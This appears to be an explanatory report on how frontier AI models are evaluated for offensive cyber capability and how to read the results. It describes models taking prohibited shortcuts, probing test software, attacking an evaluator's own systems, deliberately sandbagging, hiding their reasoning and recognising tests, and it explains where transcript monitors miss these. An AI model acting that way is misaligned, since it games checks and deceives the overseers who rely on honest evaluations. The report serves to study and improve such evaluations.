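Network logs can show whether the evidence is consistent. In the earlier example of the customer database, an invented customer record arrives at a machine outside the network. The database or backup server should have logged someone reading the record shortly before, and the firewall should have logged a transfer of about the right size. If neither server logged any access, the model probably found a copy somewhere else, perhaps in a file left over from building the range. Any security alerts help establish when each step happened.

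### Reading the transcripts

Experts can work out why a model did something, but they can't read every command in thousands of long runs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using three AI reviewers to search transcripts for cheating. Each gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. The reviewer identifies the messages that show cheating and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

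The human check matters because successful cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve it, and an automated reviewer catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag about 59 runs, about 50 of them honest.

Evaluators also need to check AI graders against experts. Wang and colleagues had two researchers label a sample of ExploitGym runs, 58 of which had a clear answer. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on all 58, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and was too lenient on the other two. Normally both judges graded each run and people settled any disagreements, which occurred in 19 of 313 cases.

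However, only the Claude judge checked Anthropic's runs of Mythos Preview. It had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 sample runs that used an unrelated flaw. Correcting for that error rate would remove only about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes.

Irregular calibrates its scoring agent on runs that experts have graded. The agent helps interpret partial progress, but a full solution still requires proof from the target.

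Outside evaluators may not see the whole record. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated cyber runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### How often models try prohibited shortcuts

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how often models try to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

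The study covered five models, with 475 runs each according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI didn't prompt any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
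| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be chance, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods have a large effect. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the testing software for answers. One model, given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

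These rates count attempts, most of which don't raise a score. They are minimums, because the AI reviewer that AISI used to count attempts may have missed some. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes results. It knows of no attempt that succeeded undetected, but it can't rule one out.

Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the prohibited action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a violation in 40% of cases.

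AISI combines manual review with AI reviewers, and considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental remedy. Hamin and Edelman also recommend closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing on which tools each test allows. A later AISI experiment, which OpenAI describes in the Astra system card, suggests that clear rules help a lot. AISI simulated hard cyber tests in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions online in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt ruled it out more explicitly.

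Evaluators can also plant a shortcut and see whether the model takes it. OpenAI hid a second flag in the equipment surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

### Scoring a run that contains a shortcut

The evaluator still has to decide what score to give a run in which the model cheated. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on the scoring rule:

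| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. If there is time, the evaluator can close the loophole and rerun the task instead.

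### When a failure isn't a lack of ability

Some tasks may be impossible. Many of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have no known solution, and all the models together solved 239. A faulty grader can also lower scores. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. This limited the score any model could reach, so OpenAI added an AI reviewer and reported the problem to the test's maintainers.

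A model may also give up too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 often decided early that a vulnerability couldn't be exploited. Its average run lasted 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

A model may still refuse tasks with its developer's filters off, because it learned to refuse in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks this way. Evaluators can account for refusals by reporting a range of scores. On a biology test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%. OpenAI also reported an upper limit of 90%, which counts all 16 refusals as correct. Leaving the refusals out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

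Time limits affect some models more than others. Under a two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the ExploitGym tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When Mythos Preview had six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, so the two-hour limit hardly affected its score.

### Sandbagging

A refusal or a timeout is easy to see in the record, but a model that deliberately underperforms can look just like one that lacks the skill. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could tell the difference. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers measure those two models' real ability. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such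 as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators.

A second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly.

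Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct example from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to measure ability may not need to know why the score was low.

It isn't clear how well this would work in a cyber test. The sandbagging models were all versions of one older open model, and sandbagging tied to a password may be easier to undo than a model's own decision to hide its ability. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas for a long attack the evaluator would need a record of someone completing a similar one. The evaluator would also need permission to retrain the model, which few developers give.

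OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", without being caught. Researchers instructed the model to do this on programming tasks and questions about dangerous knowledge. Monitoring missed most cases, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The tests show that the model can sandbag when told to, but not whether it does so on its own.

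Sandbagging lowers scores, so it gives no reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion that Astra has critical cyber capabilities. It matters more when a low score is reassuring, as with OpenAI's finding that Astra is below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### When a success isn't the skill under test

Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of published vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different published one and used that to take control. OpenAI built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, a lead that memory doesn't explain, and it discovered two zero-days in the process.

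Small details in a test environment can reveal the answer. In another OpenAI biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of a model inferred from a variable name on the test machine that exactly one would. A file name on a cyber range could similarly reveal which machine is vulnerable.

Unintended access is harder to notice because each step can look like ordinary hacking. The model might start with more rights than the designers planned, or find an administrator's password left over from building the range. AISI made an error with the starting access on its Zero Energy range. Comparing the transcript with the attack tree helps, since a model that reaches a late stage without taking the steps that lead to it has probably bypassed them.

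### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. The clue may come from the prompt, an unusually tidy network or the machine itself. AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

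Evaluators usually look for awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo treated the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests as weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

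An evaluator can also leave out the runs where a model mentions being tested and see whether the result changes. OpenAI did this when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated office programming work. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations overall, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model mentioned being tested.

This check misses a model's awareness of being tested if the model doesn't write it down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

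A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. In a test of dangerous skills, the model might hold back. It might also refuse less because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or keep trying longer because it assumes the designers left a way in. In a test of whether it respects limits, it may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered that AISI's simulated tests might be simulations, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its attacks. Evaluators could measure the effect by running two versions of a test that differ only in how obviously they are tests.

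### An audit list for published results

Readers can ask these questions about any published result. If a question goes unanswered, the error it checks for remains possible, though the result may still be correct.

For any score:

- Which version of the test did the evaluator use? ExploitGym first had 898 tasks, but OpenAI tested Astra on a version with 869, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.
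- How did the evaluator score shortcuts, and would another rule change the conclusion?
- Who read the transcripts, and could they see the model's reasoning? If an AI graded them, how often did it agree with experts, and on how many runs?
- How often did the model mention being tested?
- Could the developer block publication? OpenAI had to approve METR's summary, although METR says that it didn't change its conclusions.

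For a high score:

- Did proof of success come from the target, with a new flag for each run?
- Could the model search the internet, and were the solutions public before its training ended?
- If the model took an unexpected route, did someone check whether that route required the skill under test?

For a low score:

- Has anyone shown that the failed tasks can be solved?
- How many failures were refusals, timeouts or runs that the model abandoned early?
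- Did the evaluator try to bring out hidden ability, for example by training the model on a correct solution?

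## What the tests have found so far

In mid-2025 the best models failed nearly all of Irregular's unpublished set of hard single-skill tasks. By late 2025 they were solving about 60% of them. This figure averages the most capable public models of the time, so the best one may have scored higher. The tasks stayed the same but the scaffolds changed, and Irregular attributes the improvement to better scaffolds and training data as well as better reasoning. It found that the late-2025 models could write correct commands and interpret their output, but still lost track of the wider network and often failed to find a next step when blocked.

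Evaluators saw this weakness shrink quickly in 2026. The most recent results are from December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, with a closed one. These are the main results of the year:

| Evaluator | Model | Test | Runs | Result | Safeguards |
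|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Expert-level skill tasks | 5 per task | 73% success | Not stated |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 completed | Not stated |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 10 | 6 completed | Not stated |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 10 | 3 completed | Not stated |
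| AISI | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 2 completed (April figure), later revised to 3 | Not stated |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 10 | 1 completed | Off for the American models in the comparison |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber | 226 challenges | 86 solved | Not stated |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench | 10 scenarios | 59% average success | Not stated |
| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | 12 completed | Off |
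| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 12, one cut short | 11 completed | Off |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Several | None completed | Off |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | 10 | 3 completed | As released |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 10 | 2 completed | Off |

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI grades its skill tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. The easiest level requires a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the expert level requires ten or more years in the field. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. But only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are expert tasks, so a few that happen to suit a model can change its score a lot.

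On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs and reached the end in three of them. The seven unsuccessful runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the 16-step average of Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, which never finished. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs it completed.

The later version of Mythos Preview did better on both ranges. AISI concluded that a big jump in ability can happen without a new model release, because a developer may keep improving a model it has already announced.

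AISI first reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, and an update later that spring gave three of ten. The update doesn't explain the change, but one extra success in ten runs is too small a difference to affect any conclusion about the model.

Both ranges were undefended, so AISI designed its next ones to be harder.

### How AISI built and ran Zero Energy

The Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

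*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each part has its own system of Windows accounts, so an attacker who takes over one part doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic and runs automated endpoint protection. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers didn't plant a route to the goal.

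The model started on a machine with standard security tools and a connection to the network, but it had no username, password or internet access. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. As proof, it had to recover a hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password for those systems. The prompt included this objective but no advice on how to achieve it.

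GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure ended its twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, although AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

AISI was particularly struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's protections, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The models drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI hadn't seen a model do original research like this in its earlier ranges, where a model could make considerable progress by recognising known weaknesses and applying known techniques.

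### Time and cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Every completed run succeeded, so the cost of a success is close to the cost of a typical run.

Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run rather than a typical one. It took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). That is about a third of the typical time and cost, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker should expect. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI's staff had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it, which is little evidence of how the model compares with human attackers.

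The difference in speed between the two models could matter to a real company. If its security staff work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra would just fit into the 16 unwatched hours of a weeknight, while one by GPT-6 Astra would need a weekend. This assumes that an attack would take as long on the real network as on the simulated one, and that nothing the model did would alert the staff after hours.

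### The error in the starting position

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break into an outward-facing machine before going further. But a misconfigured router let a model make connections that appeared to come from inside, so it could directly reach the internal services and the servers that manage accounts.

The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. The number of successes doesn't change this, because all the runs had the same error.

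The mistake does less damage to the rest of the result. Models also start inside the network on The Last Ones, and many real intrusions begin with a stolen password that gives the attacker similar access. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and failed every time, so the error alone didn't make the range easy. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another where the attacker already has access.

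### Whether the result is a floor

AISI describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they did here. It notes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve performance. But several features of the test made it easier than a real attack:

| Condition | Probable effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Router error gave access to internal services | Easier |
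| Nobody monitored the network or responded to alerts | Easier |
| Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well on AISI's virtual machines | Probably easier |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Probably easier |
| No internet access | Probably harder |
| No human guidance | Harder than for a skilled attacker who can step in |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |

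The Windows protections include one that keeps login details away from an attacker who has taken over a machine.

The 12 successes can reasonably be called "a floor" for the models' general ability, because a perfect score can't show how much harder a network they could have handled. But 100% could be too high an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy as AISI intended it. The model might do just as well without the router error, but nobody has shown that yet.

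The result also doesn't show how stealthy the models were. Automated endpoint protection ran during the test, but the score counted only whether the model reached its goal, and a human team might have noticed the attack hours earlier. The goal was also narrow, since an attacker who has an administrator's password hash still has to find the valuable data, get it out and perhaps keep access for months. AISI says the test doesn't show whether the models could do these things on a live network without being caught.

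AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two results don't give a rate of progress. They do show that the kind of task models can complete has changed. In April, the best public result was three complete runs through an undefended network that had a planted path. In November, AISI tested a model that found its own way through a network specialists had tried to secure, and it succeeded in every attempt.

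The first results on Zero Energy were all for OpenAI models. AISI has since tested Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and neither completed the range. But Mythos 5 dates from June, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Outside evaluators appear not to have published comparable results for Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's lead on this range reflects a real advantage or just the order in which AISI tested the models.

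### What GPT-6 Astra did on Irregular's tests

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of targets than AISI did. The simplest tests no longer distinguish between the best models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's single-skill tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85% respectively. Only the evasion tasks left much room for improvement, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

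The models differed much more on long attacks. Average success on the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Models were bad at this kind of work in late 2025. GPT-6 Astra also solved a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, but many of its runs failed.

The largest change was on FrontierCyber, where both models attempted the same snapshot:

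| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates did not consistently fall as predicted difficulty rose. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The bands may contain different kinds of product, some of which happen to suit a model, or Irregular may have misjudged the difficulty of some challenges. The results from the three lower bands are therefore not yet enough to conclude that GPT-6 Astra copes with one level of difficulty and struggles at the next.

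GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during these tests, and Irregular is reporting them to the parties concerned. One was in the then-latest version of a widely used open-source database, and the model used it to run its own commands on the server. Another was in part of a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

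These discoveries vary in seriousness. The database flaw would be useful to an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server, but the phone flaw requires the victim to install an app and give it access to messages.

Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra solved a hardened network in every completed run. The results probably differ because the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened". AISI's network, Zero Energy, is a company network set up according to good practice, but its size gives an attacker many places to look for a mistake. Irregular's hardest challenges involve individual products with all their protections in place, which leaves an attacker far fewer options.

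### How far open-weight models lag

A developer can monitor a closed model's users, block them or withdraw the model. These controls don't work once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and they can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders get some warning of which capabilities will become available without these controls.

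AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

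DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, had a wider gap between its results on the separate tasks and on The Last Ones. It was about five months behind the frontier on the separate tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models for hacking even when it was new. Testing it only on separate tasks would have made it look closer to the frontier than it was. AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of either model, so their scores may somewhat understate what they can do.

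Open-weight models were also much cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of a run is misleading when one model gets further than another, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker with many easy targets would have a strong reason to prefer the cheaper model.

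AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July but could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to NIST, the American standards agency that published the results. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

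Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same range with the same token limit. That would put Kimi K3 about five months behind, in the middle of AISI's range for the gap. But Kimi K3 looked much weaker at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. It therefore seems further behind at breaking difficult software than at following an attack through a network, a difference that can't be seen from a single estimate in months.

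### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities because of fears about AI-powered attacks.

On 8 December, AISI announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, is a small corporate network with real-time antivirus software on every machine, up-to-date patches and signed traffic. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on Doing Life, and Mythos 5 in two of ten.

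Ten runs per model are too few to show that two models are equal. If their true success rates were 40% and 20%, the better model would still be tied, behind or only one success ahead in about 40% of such comparisons. AISI's claim is more convincing because the models also performed similarly on the other two ranges, though on Zero Energy, the hardest of them, this is partly because neither model could finish.

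According to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any tasks. This setup was a fair way to compare the models' abilities, but a member of the public would get much closer to the tested performance from Kimi K3.1 Pro than from Mythos 5.

Moonshot reduced the model's offensive ability, but the model evidently still at least matched the best closed models of June. The reduction may still have had a large effect, but this can't be measured because AISI tested only the released version and there is no score from before the change.

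Faisal also reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. If that figure excludes failed runs, and each failed run cost as much as a successful one, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on a network like Doing Life. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost more, at $168, but Zero Energy is a much harder target.

Mythos 5 came out in June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was four months behind when Moonshot released it and five months behind when the weights became public. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held while the abilities available to everyone have grown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. Those dates are an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that the gap it had measured couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce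 the large jumps that closed models had made that spring. The jump to Zero Energy came even later.

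## What a result says about the risk of releasing a model

A capability test shows what a model did on the evaluator's computers, but a release decision depends on what people will do with the model elsewhere once it is available. Several more things have to go wrong before a high score leads to harm.

### From a test score to harm

Suppose an attacker wants to use a released model against a company. The attack does serious harm only if all of these are true:

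1. The model is able to carry out the attack.
2. The released version still helps, despite its safeguards.
3. The attacker gets access to the model and tries.
4. The company's defences fail.
5. Serious harm follows.

A capability test measures what a model can do. It gives no information about how well the safeguards work, because evaluators usually switch them off. A test on a range with security software or defenders gives some evidence about whether an attack would get past defenses, though only for one network. To estimate how likely people are to attempt misuse, a developer has to look at who has tried to misuse its earlier models. The damage from a successful attack depends on the victim, for instance on whether it keeps backups that ransomware can't reach.

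A test score doesn't fully settle what a model can do against real systems, because they differ from simulated ones. The British government made this point in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, its account of a month-long trial in which nine government organisations used frontier models to search public government code for weaknesses. Participants reported 407 findings, some of them already known, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The most serious could have let an outsider bypass a login or run commands on a government machine. Staff divided the work into stages and checked important findings themselves, so the trial shows more about what experts can do with a model than about what a model can do alone. Attackers also don't use every flaw that a model could find, and the organisations found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of these.

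The probabilities in the next table are invented. They apply to one criminal group over one year, and each assumes that everything above it in the table has already happened. The same model, with the same test score, is released in two ways:

| | Closed model, with safeguards and vetting | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model can carry out the attack | 90% | 90% |
| Released version still helps | 2% | 95% |
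| Group gets access and tries | 20% | 60% |
| Company's defences fail | 30% | 30% |
| Serious harm follows | 50% | 50% |
| **All five** | **0.054%** | **7.7%** |

The open-weight release is about 140 times as risky as the closed one. If the open-weight model had scored 30% on the test, its risk would be 2.6%, still nearly 50 times that of the closed model.

Small risks from individual groups can add up to a large total. With 1,000 such groups, the expected number of harmful attacks per year is about 0.5 for the closed model and 77 for the open-weight one. The closed model's figure depends heavily on the 2%, which is the hardest number to estimate. If someone published a reliable jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's refusals), the 2% might rise to 50% for every group at once, and the expected number of attacks would rise to about 14.

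The risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds, and some of these attacks would have happened anyway. A group that could do the same thing with a model it already has gains little from a new one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so the question of whether to relax safeguards could come up soon after any release.

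### The inability argument

In other dangerous industries, engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. If that is true, nobody has to estimate how well the safeguards work or how many attackers will try to misuse the model.

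AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, developed a version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer identifies the ways in which the model could lead to harm, called risk models. It then chooses proxy tasks to represent them, decides how to run the tasks, and connects the results to the main claim that the risk is acceptable. For the earlier example of the customer database, the argument might look like this:

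- Risk model: a beginner with one stolen password uses the model to copy a company's customer records.
- Proxy task: the model, working alone, copies the records from a simulated network of 50 computers.
- Setting: safeguards off, a well-tuned scaffold and $1,000 of model use.
- Result: 72 failures in 72 runs, so the true success rate is probably below 5%.
- Conclusion: the model would help a beginner too little to make the risk unacceptable.

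Writing out the argument makes its assumptions easier to find. The simulated network might be harder to attack than a typical company's, or the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold. A model that can't complete the attack alone might also still help a person complete it.

OpenAI used to rely on this kind of argument. In the April 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe cybersecurity risks.

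Once a model solves a range, its developer can't argue that it lacks the capability the range tests. A developer needs many failed runs to show that a model probably can't do something, but one genuine success shows that it can. In practice, the argument fails earlier, when the developer can no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI reached that point with Astra on 6 August 2026, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had critical capabilities.

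The developer could instead make a narrower claim based on harder tests. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven elite challenges in FrontierCyber, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But if the seven challenges are treated as a sample, seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 41% on challenges of that kind. The narrower claim also reassures only organisations with very well-protected systems, not a company with 50 computers and nobody watching the alerts.

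Harder tests don't stay unsolved for long. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to its co-founder David Slater. Armadin sells AI-based attack testing, so it has a reason to advertise this. The Astra models also solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. A developer can almost always find some test that its model fails, so it should decide before testing which failures would count as reassuring.

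### The protection argument

Once a developer accepts that its model can carry out serious attacks, it has to argue that its protections will prevent them. OpenAI's framework suggests three claims that could support this argument against malicious users:

- Robustness: users can't get harmful help, because the model refuses even when they try to trick it.
- Usage monitoring: the model may sometimes help, but automated systems or staff stop the user before the harm becomes unacceptable.
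- Trust-based access: the people who get access won't use the model to cause serious harm.

Under the framework, staff should choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it has to reach.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate isn't enough to judge the risk because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers will succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI's other filters might catch some of them. OpenAI also uses a stricter measure, in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers and the model passes only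 if it resists every attempt.

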